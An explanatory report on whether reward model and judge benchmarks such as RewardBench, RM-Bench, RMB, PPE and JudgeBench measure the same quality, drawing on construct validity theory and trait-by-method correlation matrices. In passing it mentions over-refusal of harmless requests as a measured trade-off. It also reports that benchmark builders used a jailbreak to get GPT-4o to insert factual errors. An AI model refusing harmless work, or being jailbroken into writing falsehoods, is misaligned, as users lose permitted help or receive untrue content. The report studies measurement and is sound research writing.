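# Do reward model benchmarks measure the same thing?

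## What reward models and judges are, and how benchmarks score them

A reward model is an AI model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for a better response. Developers use that number to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to choose among their outputs. A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to compare two responses or rate one, and it gives its verdict as text. Both stand in for human evaluators, who are slow and expensive. Since 2024, researchers have published about a dozen benchmarks for reward models and judges. Each is a collection of responses with an answer key, used to score the models and rank them in a table. A developer who picks a reward model from such a table assumes that a high rank reflects some quality that carries over to other material, but it is an open question whether the benchmarks have any such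 quality in common.

### Learning from pairs

Developers train reward models on comparisons between responses. A person reads a prompt and two responses and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". In some datasets, a checking program or another language model picks the better response instead. To build the reward model, developers copy a language model and replace the layers that produce words with a layer that produces a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *RewardBench*. Training adjusts this copy so that chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones.

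The link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. During training, the penalty on each pair is log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score)). If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, and training adjusts the model more.

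The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. This means a reward model's scores have no natural zero, and a 4.5 on one prompt need not mean a better response than a 3 on another, so the benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt.

Some entries in the RewardBench table are language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues score each response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the model from which training started.

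### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. A developer draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a language model solves a certain problem 30% of the time. The probability that at least one of eight independent draws is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A perfect reward model would therefore raise the success rate from 30% to 94%, while one that scored at random would leave it at 30%. More draws do not always help. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) plots success against the number of draws, up to 32, and many of the curves for a set of coding problems turn downward. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that happens to score very well.

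Reinforcement learning uses a reward model's scores to change the language model itself. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This repeats over many prompts. When the reward model has learned from people's choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Errors in the scores have wider effects in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection. If a reward model favours length, best-of-N returns the longer of a few ordinary responses, whereas reinforcement learning can train the language model to be long-winded in all its responses.

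### Judges

The reward models described so far don't generate text. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls them "discriminative" and contrasts them with "generative" reward models, which this report calls judges. To use a judge, a developer gives a language model a single text containing the user's prompt, the responses and some instructions, and the model's reply contains a verdict.

A judge's score depends a good deal on its prompt. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when the prompt only asked which response it preferred, and 56.6% when the prompt told it to work out its own answer first and then analyse both responses.

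Unlike reward models that score each response separately, judges read both responses in one text, so the order can also sway their verdict. Tan and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and counted a pair as wrong if the verdict flipped. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first response would score zero. A reward model that guessed would score 50%. PandaLM, an early trained judge, scored 13% on JudgeBench. That is far below 50%, but it probably reflects verdicts that changed with the order or ended in ties more than a tendency to prefer wrong answers.

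### One item from start to finish

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the animal in a physics thought experiment that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct response explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong response is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition".

To make these pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to make it insert a factual error into that answer. Human annotators checked that the first version was true and that the second contained the error, and the researchers dropped the prompt if either check failed. Each item's label marks the true version as the chosen response and the false one as the rejected response.

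Next, the reward model under test scores each response on its own. One model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. The correct response scored higher, so the item counts as a win. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 means only a 50.2% probability that the correct response is preferred, but the scoring rule ignores the size of the gap. The researchers also tried a longer version of the wrong response, with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66, so the reward model loses against this version, even though the factual error is the same. Accuracy, the figure in most tables, is the share of items that a model wins.

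Best-of-N items work the same way with more candidates. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model gets the item right only if it scores the correct response highest. Random scoring gets 25% of these items right.

### Seven benchmarks

The table covers the benchmarks that appear most often in comparisons of reward models. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts that are scored separately.

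| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Source of the labels | Format | Chance level | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues | Basic ability in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning | Existing datasets and new pairs, with human verification | Pairwise | 50% | 2,985 pairs |
| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues | Factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus, and fair treatment of equally good answers ("ties") | Differs by skill: language models, checking programs, rubrics, human checks | Best of four, except ties | 25%, except ties | 1,865 prompts |
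| RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues | Sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style | Human checks, unit tests, known answers | Pairwise, nine style pairings per prompt | 50% | 1,327 prompts |
| RMB, by Zhou and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 real-world scenarios | Ratings by GPT-4 | Pairwise and best-of-N | 50% for pairs, at most 33% for lists | 17,131 pairs and 3,786 lists |
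| PPE Preference, by Frick and colleagues | Agreement with human preference | Votes by users of Chatbot Arena | Pairwise | 50% | 16,038 pairs |
| PPE Correctness, by Frick and colleagues | Telling correct from incorrect answers by the same language model | Automatic answer checks | Best-of-N up to 32, and pairwise | 50% for pairs; for best-of-N, the share of correct responses | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each |
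| JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues | Factual and logical correctness on hard questions | Automatic answer checks | Pairwise, in both orders for judges | 50% for reward models, 25% for a coin-tossing judge | 350 pairs |

The same score can reflect different performance on different benchmarks because the accuracy expected from guessing varies. A reward model that scores 60% on JudgeBench is 10 points above guessing, while one that scores 60% on the best-of-four items of RewardBench 2 is 35 points above it. Published totals are also not always consistent. The RMB paper reports over 18,000 pairs, but its counts by category add up to 17,131. The original RewardBench score included a fifth section, at half weight, that drew on older preference datasets and that later comparisons usually leave out.

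The benchmarks differ most in where their labels come from. The labels in PPE Preference come from 6,120 people, writing in more than 121 languages, who voted on pairs of anonymous responses at Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models. No one checked whether the winning response was true. Frick and colleagues exclude ties when they compute accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the response pairs in RMB. For each query, GPT-4 listed up to five features that a good response should have, then rated each response from 1 to 5 against them. The researchers then paired responses that had different ratings. Human annotators given a sample of the pairs agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs, so a reward model that matched every RMB label would still disagree with people on about a quarter of the pairs.

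JudgeBench and PPE Correctness take their questions from existing exams and coding contests with known answers or tests, so a program, rather than opinion, decides which responses are right. For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Both responses in a pair therefore come from the same model and have much the same style. They then used GPT-4o-mini to check the program's grading, because the program had marked some correct answers wrong over trivial formatting issues.

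RewardBench 2 uses several methods to decide which responses are right. For factuality, Malik and colleagues keep a label only if two language models agree on it. For precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u", a program checks the response. For mathematics, they combine a majority vote among sampled answers with a manual check of every item. Ties items can have several right answers. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven, and a reward model does well if it scores all seven above every wrong answer and keeps the gap between right and wrong answers wider than the spread among the right ones.

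### Where the scores stand

JudgeBench was difficult when it came out in October 2024. Of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested, the best scored 64.3%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later reported 70.2% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, another reward model from 2024, and 83.4% for the best of its own models. In June 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reported results for 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released that February, matched 96.4% of the JudgeBench labels, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%.

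Part of the rise in judges' scores comes from a more lenient scoring rule. Norman and colleagues took one verdict per item and excluded ties, which gave GPT-4o a score of 66.7%, ten points higher than under the original two-order rule. The prompts also differed, so the rule may not account for all ten points. Most of the improvement is still real, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 30 points higher than GPT-4o in the 2026 study, which used the same procedure for both. The order at the top is less certain, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.875 to 0.841) on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

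A benchmark saturates when the best models come so close to a perfect score that it can no longer separate them. RewardBench saturated first. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% of its labels in the 2026 study, and the best Skywork model had already scored 97.8% in 2025. In 2024, Tan and colleagues already suspected that contamination explained part of the reasoning scores on RewardBench, because many developers train reward models on one of the datasets that supplied its mathematics items. RM-Bench has also saturated. The best score in its own paper was about 70%, and the Skywork model scored 96.0% a year later. In mid-2025 that model scored 89.3% on RMB, 87.2% on PPE Correctness, 86.5% on RewardBench 2 and 79.8% on PPE Preference. The last score may leave less room for improvement than it seems to, because people often disagree about which of two responses is better.

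The Skywork model leads all seven benchmarks among reward models with public results, as one would expect if the benchmarks measured a single quality, but the older models in the same comparison fit that idea badly. Of the 24 earlier reward models that Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI list with scores on all seven, Starling-RM-34B is last on RewardBench, with 80.8%, and first on RMB, with 72.0%. Its high rank on RMB does not seem to be an accident of one team's measurements, since Zhou and colleagues had also found it the best discriminative reward model they tested.

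QRM-Gemma-2-27B has the opposite profile. It ranks third on RewardBench and ties for first on RewardBench 2, but comes last on RMB, PPE Preference and JudgeBench. On RMB it scored below a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters, one-fifteenth its size. A developer relying on RewardBench 2 could reasonably have chosen it over the other 23 models.

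## What it would mean for the benchmarks to measure one thing

QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties for first place on RewardBench 2 and comes last on RMB. These ranks conflict only if the two benchmarks measure the same thing. Nobody would suspect the tests if a person did well on an eye test and badly on a hearing test, but they would if two eye tests disagreed this much. We can't observe the quality of a reward model directly. The same is true of intelligence and anxiety, which is why psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what makes two tests measure the same thing.

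### Constructs and the evidence for them

The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). An employer can check whether a test predicts job performance by comparing its scores with actual performance, but a psychologist measuring anxiety has no single outcome to compare scores with. Cronbach and Meehl call the quality being measured in such cases a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

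A construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose it also correlates 0.45 with ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two, only anxiety would explain all of these results.

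On this account, two different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although they measure the two differently, because one theory covers both. For reward models, a network around "recognising correct answers" might include high scores on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, more correct picks in best-of-N selection, and a lower score for a response when a true statement in it is replaced with a false one. If one of these predictions failed, the test might not measure the construct, the theory might be wrong, or the study might have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an unexpectedly low correlation between two tests does not show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the construct.

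People can also come to trust a test more than the standard they first used to check it. They first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the thermometer partly because it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then gave more consistent results, so people came to trust it over touch. Human judgement may similarly lose authority as a standard for reward models. A program that checks an exam answer is a better guide to correctness than a voter who skims two responses. RMB is a less clear case, because the disagreements between GPT-4 and the human annotators do not show whose labels were better.

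Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A high RewardBench score could be good evidence that a reward model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, but poor evidence that it will help train a good chatbot. Interpretations can fail because a test is too narrow, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. JudgeBench, which contains only questions with checkable answers, would be too narrow as a test of general helpfulness. Interpretations can also fail because something other than the quality being tested affects the scores, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. If developers trained reward models on a source of RewardBench's mathematics items, as Tan and colleagues suspected, some models score higher than their skill at judging mathematics warrants.

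What is irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas could distort a test of mathematical knowledge, but is a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader ability in the standards of the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics. Similarly, the style of a response, such as clear formatting, is irrelevant if a benchmark is meant to measure correctness, but part of the construct if it is meant to measure what users like.

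Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Cronbach, Meehl and Messick are instead mainly concerned with the evidence for an interpretation of test scores.

A strong argument for the causal view is that correlation is a poor guide to what a test measures. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Similarly, if larger reward models did better on both mathematics and safety items, a mathematics benchmark and a safety benchmark would correlate without measuring the same thing. Tests that do measure the same thing can also fail to correlate. Two good rulers give uncorrelated readings on rods of equal length, because their readings vary only through measurement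 error. Two saturated benchmarks could correlate weakly for the same reason, even if both measured the same quality well when the models were further apart.

Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the process that leads from the attribute to the score. This is easier with reward models than with people, since a researcher can change one feature of a response and score it again. In the Schrödinger's cat item from RM-Bench, for example, an extra clause changed the score far more than the factual error did. It would take many such items to show how strongly truth affects a given reward model's scores. That sensitivity could well be a real attribute on which reward models differ. "Overall quality" is less obviously a real attribute, since it may just be a name for an average.

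### One cause or a sum of parts

In a reflective measure, one quality causes all the scores. General intelligence is the usual example. If it exists, people with more of it should do better at reasoning, knowledge and memory tests alike. In symbols, each test score is

score = loading × quality + error

where the loading is how strongly the quality affects that test. If the scores and the quality are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. A set of reflective tests that did not correlate would be a failure.

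In a formative measure, the parts make up the quality:

quality = weight₁ × part₁ + weight₂ × part₂ + weight₃ × part₃

Edwards (2011) explains that the parts of a formative model may or may not correlate. Some versions add a remainder for whatever the parts leave out, and without it the construct is exactly the weighted sum of its parts. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (2025) says that reflective and formative constructs differ in how they exist as well as in causation. A reflective construct exists before anyone measures it, while a formative one exists because its parts are combined.

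Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022), in *Should indicators be correlated?*, argue for formative measures of healthcare quality and give the Apgar score as a typical example. Shortly after birth, staff rate a baby's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and add up the ratings. A baby who is blue all over but otherwise well gets an 8, and so does a baby whose only problems are a slow heartbeat and weak breathing. Several signs may worsen together, for example when a baby lacks oxygen, but the score does not depend on this. If skin colour and heart rate were unrelated, staff would have more reason to check both.

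An average over chat, mathematics and safety sections could estimate a single quality or combine several separate ones, since the arithmetic is the same. One way to tell which is to consider the effect of removing a section. Some RewardBench totals include the section of older preference data, and others leave it out. If one quality drives all the sections, both totals estimate it, and the shorter version is only a little less precise. But if the total combines separate qualities, the two versions measure different things under the same name.

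The formative reading seems the better starting assumption. A developer wants a reward model to detect a mistake in a proof and to prefer a refusal when a user asks for help with a crime. The developer would want both abilities even if they were unrelated, though they may still have a common cause. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compare the rankings of 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and warn that a single dimension of general ability may drive performance on many of them. They also mention the Apgar score as a measure for which methods that look for one underlying quality would be unsuitable.

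If the average is formative, its weights need a justification. Suppose one reward model scores 90% on chat, 60% on mathematics and 90% on safety, and another scores 75%, 90% and 75%. With equal weights, both average 80%. If mathematics counts double, the first averages 75% and the second 82.5%. The correct weights depend on what the developer wants to use the reward model for, not on any fact about the models themselves.

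A formative average can still make sense if mathematics and safety scores have a low correlation, but not if two mathematics sections that are supposed to test the same skill do. RMB and RewardBench 2 add up different parts, so there is little reason to expect their totals to agree.

Researchers disagree about whether a sum of parts is a measurement. By the definition of Borsboom and colleagues it seems not to be, because no separate attribute behind the parts causes the scores. On that view the total is an index, like a consumer price index, and the question of validity applies only to each part. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a paper in the philosophy of science, notes that people usually think of measurement as working like a thermometer, where temperature causes the reading, and that recent work in social science challenges the idea that all measurement works this way.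 For someone choosing a reward model, knowing which parts went into the total matters more than whether it is called a measurement.

### Four things a benchmark could be measuring

Reward model benchmarks could be measuring at least four different constructs:

- **Agreement with human preference** is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response that people choose. PPE Preference tests this.
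- **Detection of correct answers** is how often it scores a correct response above an incorrect one. JudgeBench and PPE Correctness test this.
- **Resistance to style** is how little its rankings change when only the length, wording or formatting of the responses changes. RM-Bench tests this together with the detection of errors.
- **Usefulness as a training signal** is how good a language model becomes when developers train it on the scores. None of the seven benchmarks measures this directly, since it would take a training run for each reward model.

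On many pairs these go together, because people often prefer the correct answer. An invented example shows how they can come apart. A user asks for the original price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. One response is just "£100", which is correct. The other sets out neat steps, adds 20% to £80, and arrives at £96, which is wrong. Seven in ten people who glance at the two responses choose the second. A reward model gives the bare correct answer 1.2 and the neat wrong answer 2.0. The researcher then has it score the two missing versions, a correct answer with steps and a bare wrong answer:

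| Answer | Number only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| £100 (correct) | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| £96 (wrong) | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The reward model predicts human preference very well on the original pair, but it fails to identify the correct answer. It scores the wrong answer, which most people chose, 0.8 higher than the correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a 69% chance that a person prefers the wrong answer, which is almost exactly the share of people who did.

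The reward model also fails on resistance to style. When both responses have the same format, it scores the correct one 0.3 points higher, so it has some ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. But including steps raises a response's score by 1.1 points, which is enough to reverse the ranking when only the wrong answer has them.

The reward model's usefulness for training depends partly on the language model being trained. If the language model can write all four versions, the correct answer with steps scores highest, and training makes the best response more common. If the language model gets the answer right only when it gives a bare number, its highest-scoring response is the neat wrong answer, and training makes the language model worse.

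Another reward model that ignored formatting and always scored £100 above £96 would get the opposite result on the first three constructs. Researchers cannot use a benchmark to determine which of the two models is better until someone has decided what "better" means. Cronbach and Meehl give a similar example from psychology. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

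### How often benchmark papers define what they measure

Benchmark papers often leave this decision unclear. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini and then human reviewers selected those that introduced a suitable benchmark, and 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each selected paper.

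Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. Of those definitions, 52.2% were widely agreed and 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The problem was common among alignment benchmarks. Bean and colleagues' example of a contested quality is harmlessness, which is one of the two qualities RMB is meant to measure.

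Of the papers, 61.2% treated the quality being measured as a composite of several abilities, and 36.5% treated it as a single whole. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure appeared in 53.4%. The most relevant comparison here, between the benchmark and others for a similar quality, appeared in 35.2%, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The problem also affects other benchmarks that use language models as judges, as 17.1% of the benchmarks did for at least some of their scoring.

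These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues studied language model benchmarks in general, so the rates for reward model benchmarks could differ. Still, the seven benchmarks here have the same weakness to some degree. "Helpfulness" and "basic ability in chat" are much more open to interpretation than "telling correct from incorrect answers."

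### Four explanations for disagreement

When two benchmarks rank reward models differently, the cause could be random error, the method of testing, a real difference between abilities, or a badly specified construct. Each would leave a different pattern in the correlations:

| Explanation | Tests of the same skill in different formats | Tests of different skills in the same format | Further sign |
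|---|---|---|---|
| Random error around one shared quality | High, but below 1 | About as high | Correlations rise as the tests get longer |
| Method | Low | High | Changing the format changes the ranking |
| Several traits | High | Low | The pattern recurs with new items and formats |
| Badly specified construct | Uneven, with some tests of the "same" skill unrelated or opposed | No clear pattern | Grouping tests by what their items require restores order |

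Random error limits how strongly two benchmarks can correlate. Suppose 90% of the variance in scores on one benchmark, and 80% on another, reflects stable differences between reward models. Even if both measure exactly the same quality, they should correlate at only √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. Random error could therefore explain a correlation of 0.80, but a correlation of 0.30 would suggest another cause. If random error were the only problem, sharing a topic or a format would not affect how strongly two benchmarks correlate.

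If ability matters most, a pairwise mathematics test should agree better with a best-of-four mathematics test than with a pairwise safety test. If format matters most, the opposite should be true. Tests may also agree because they share other parts of their method. Their labels may come from the same kind of source, such as GPT-4 or an answer-checking program, or the same language model may have written their responses.

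A badly specified construct is easy to confuse with several traits, because both involve more than one ability. The difference is whether the names of the tests match the abilities. If mathematics tests rank models similarly, and so do safety tests, the names match. If two tests called "safety" rank models differently, the name may cover two different things. Desai and colleagues found a clear example among general language model benchmarks. Models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on tests of over-refusal, which check that a model does not refuse harmless ones. Averaging the two as "safety" would hide this trade-off, and two safety benchmarks that mix them in different proportions could rank the same models in opposite orders even if neither contained an error. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a low correlation between benchmarks for the same concept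 as ambiguous, because one of the benchmarks may be invalid or both may be valid for different versions of the concept.

The explanations can also be true together. QRM-Gemma-2-27B might have come last on RMB partly because it judges harmlessness badly and partly because its preferences differ from those of GPT-4, which supplied the labels. Comparing two total scores cannot separate these causes. RMB differs from RewardBench 2 in its topics, label source and format, so a low correlation between them would fit almost any of the explanations. To separate them, researchers need tests that vary the skill and the method one at a time, which is the idea behind the trait-by-method matrix.

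## Testing validity by correlating traits and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the trait-by-method matrix. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate all the scores with one another. The design assumes that no test measures only a trait. Campbell and Fiske call each test a "trait-method unit" because its scores depend both on its content and on procedures that could also be used to measure other content.

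### Reading the matrix

Suppose researchers test a large number of reward models on mathematics and on safety, and test each skill both with pairs and with best-of-four items. Every reward model then has four scores. With invented numbers, the correlations might look like this:

| | Mathematics, pairs | Safety, pairs | Mathematics, best-of-four | Safety, best-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, pairs | (0.72) | | | |
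| Safety, pairs | 0.47 | (0.72) | | |
| Mathematics, best-of-four | 0.36 | 0.11 | (0.72) | |
| Safety, best-of-four | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.47 | (0.72) |

Each number in brackets is a reliability, the correlation between a test and a second version of it with new items of the same kind. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ones.

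The two correlations of 0.36 are between tests of the same skill in different formats. Campbell and Fiske call these cells the validity diagonal. The correlations of 0.47 are between tests of different skills in the same format, which they call "heterotrait-monomethod" values. The correlations of 0.11 are between tests that share neither skill nor format, and serve as a baseline.

For convergent validity, tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. For discriminant validity, Campbell and Fiske add three conditions:

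- Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate more than tests that share neither trait nor method.
- They should also correlate more than tests of different traits that share a method.
- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the researchers use.

In the invented matrix, mathematics scores in the two formats correlate at 0.36. This is above zero and above the baseline of 0.11, but below the 0.47 correlation between mathematics pairs and safety pairs. A reward model's score on mathematics pairs therefore predicts its score on safety pairs better than it predicts its mathematics score in the other format. Testing the condition about patterns requires at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them.

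### How the method can outweigh the trait

The invented numbers come from a simple model of each score:

score = 0.6 × trait + 0.6 × method + error

The trait is skill at mathematics or at safety. The method part is whatever makes a reward model do better or worse in one format regardless of subject. For example, some reward models may occasionally give a poor response a very high score. They would fail best-of-four items more often than pairs, because each best-of-four item has three wrong responses instead of one.

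If every part is on a standard scale, trait and method each account for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the variance in scores, and error accounts for the remaining 28%. Suppose also that the two skills correlate at 0.3 and that the two method parts are unrelated. The correlations then follow from what each pair of tests shares:

- same skill, different format: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- different skill, same format: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.47
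- different skill, different format: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.11

Trait and method have equal loadings here, but tests of different skills in the same format correlate more strongly than tests of the same skill in different formats. This is because the two skills are related, which slightly raises the same-format correlation. With the method loading at 0.6, the trait loading would have to exceed about 0.72 for the same-skill correlation to be higher.

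A researcher who had only part of this matrix could easily misread it. Given only the correlation of 0.47 between the two pairwise tests, they might conclude that both measure the general quality of a reward model. They might also take the correlation of 0.36 between the two mathematics tests, seen alone, as modest support for both tests. Campbell and Fiske found that most published evidence in psychology consisted of such fragments, which hid how strong the effects of method were.

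The result also depends on how different the methods are. Suppose that the two method parts correlate at 0.5, perhaps because GPT-4 labelled the items in both formats. This adds 0.18 to every correlation across formats. The same-skill correlation rises to 0.54, which is above 0.47, so the matrix passes a condition it failed before, although the trait contributes no more than it did. The gap between the same-skill correlation and the baseline stays at 0.25. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise researchers to pick methods that have as little in common as possible, and to judge validity by that gap when the methods overlap.

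### What psychologists found

Most of the early matrices Campbell and Fiske collected failed. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as the reliability of the ratings. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Animal experiments had the same problem. Hunger and thirst in rats correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated at 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

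A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. In the 1930s, the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared a test of "social intelligence" with a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31 and tended to correlate more with parts of the mental alertness test, so there was little reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate ability.

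Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same numbers, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. With this arrangement, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity. Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the researcher wants to measure, and the same is true of the style variants in RM-Bench.

Even when the results are good, the matrix can show that a mathematics test differs from a safety test, but not that it differs from an instruction-following test that was left out. When two tests of the same trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither test measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Other correlations in the matrix may suggest which is right. For example, if one of the two tests correlates highly with tests of another trait, it may be measuring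 that trait instead.

### From reading the matrix to fitting a model

Campbell and Fiske judged their matrices by eye. They thought summary statistics were premature because they wanted researchers to use the matrix to improve their tests, not to make a final judgment about them. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) list three problems with this approach: it has no formal tests of whether one correlation is really higher than another, the line between trait and method is often unclear, and the observed correlations mix real relationships with measurement error.

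Measurement error can easily create a false method effect. Suppose the best-of-four tests in the invented matrix were much shorter, and their reliability fell from 0.72 to 0.36. The correlation between tests of the same skill in different formats would drop from 0.36 to 0.25, while the two pairwise tests would still correlate at 0.47. Format would seem to matter more, although only the amount of noise had changed.

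From the 1970s, researchers turned to confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates the hidden parts of each score from the correlations. In the standard version, as in the toy model above, each score depends on one trait, one method and error. Traits can correlate with each other, and so can methods. Unlike in the toy model, the loadings are unknown, so software searches for the values that best reproduce the correlation matrix.

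Two traits and two methods are too few for this. The invented matrix would be the same if traits accounted for 30% of the variance and methods for 42%, with a correlation of 0.16 between the traits and 0.14 between the methods. The correlations therefore can't distinguish this alternative from the original 36% and 36%. Marsh and Bailey's *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* therefore defines the general model for at least three traits and three methods.

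Even with larger matrices, the software often fails to produce a usable solution. It may not reach a solution at all, or the solution may include an impossible value, such as a negative variance. Marsh and Bailey built 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and another 180 from simulated data. The general model gave a usable solution for 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. *Estimation problems in the block-diagonal model of the multitrait-multimethod matrix* reports similar problems with the same kind of model in 17 of 18 published matrices. In its simulations, a trivial error in specifying a single parameter was enough to cause them.

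A simpler alternative drops the method factors and lets the errors of tests that share a method correlate. In Marsh and Bailey's study, this "correlated uniqueness" model gave usable solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. But it assumes that different methods are unrelated. If the methods overlap, as in the example with GPT-4 labels, the model would attribute the whole same-skill correlation of 0.54 to the trait, when the trait contributes only 0.36. Lance, Noble and Scullen (2002), in *A critique of the correlated trait-correlated method and correlated uniqueness models*, prefer the general model in most cases, despite its failures, because they find the alternative theoretically weaker.

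As a compromise, Marsh and colleagues suggest using several indicators for each combination of trait and method, estimating the correlations with measurement error removed, and then applying Campbell and Fiske's conditions to those correlations with significance tests. Their demonstration uses 18,047 students, far more subjects than reward model research has. The Skywork comparison, for example, has 24 earlier reward models with scores on all seven benchmarks, whereas Marsh and Bailey cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 cases and preferably 200. With so few models, a careful reading of the correlation matrix, with error margins, is probably more trustworthy than a factor model with many parameters.

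### Fifty-six benchmarks of ordinary language models

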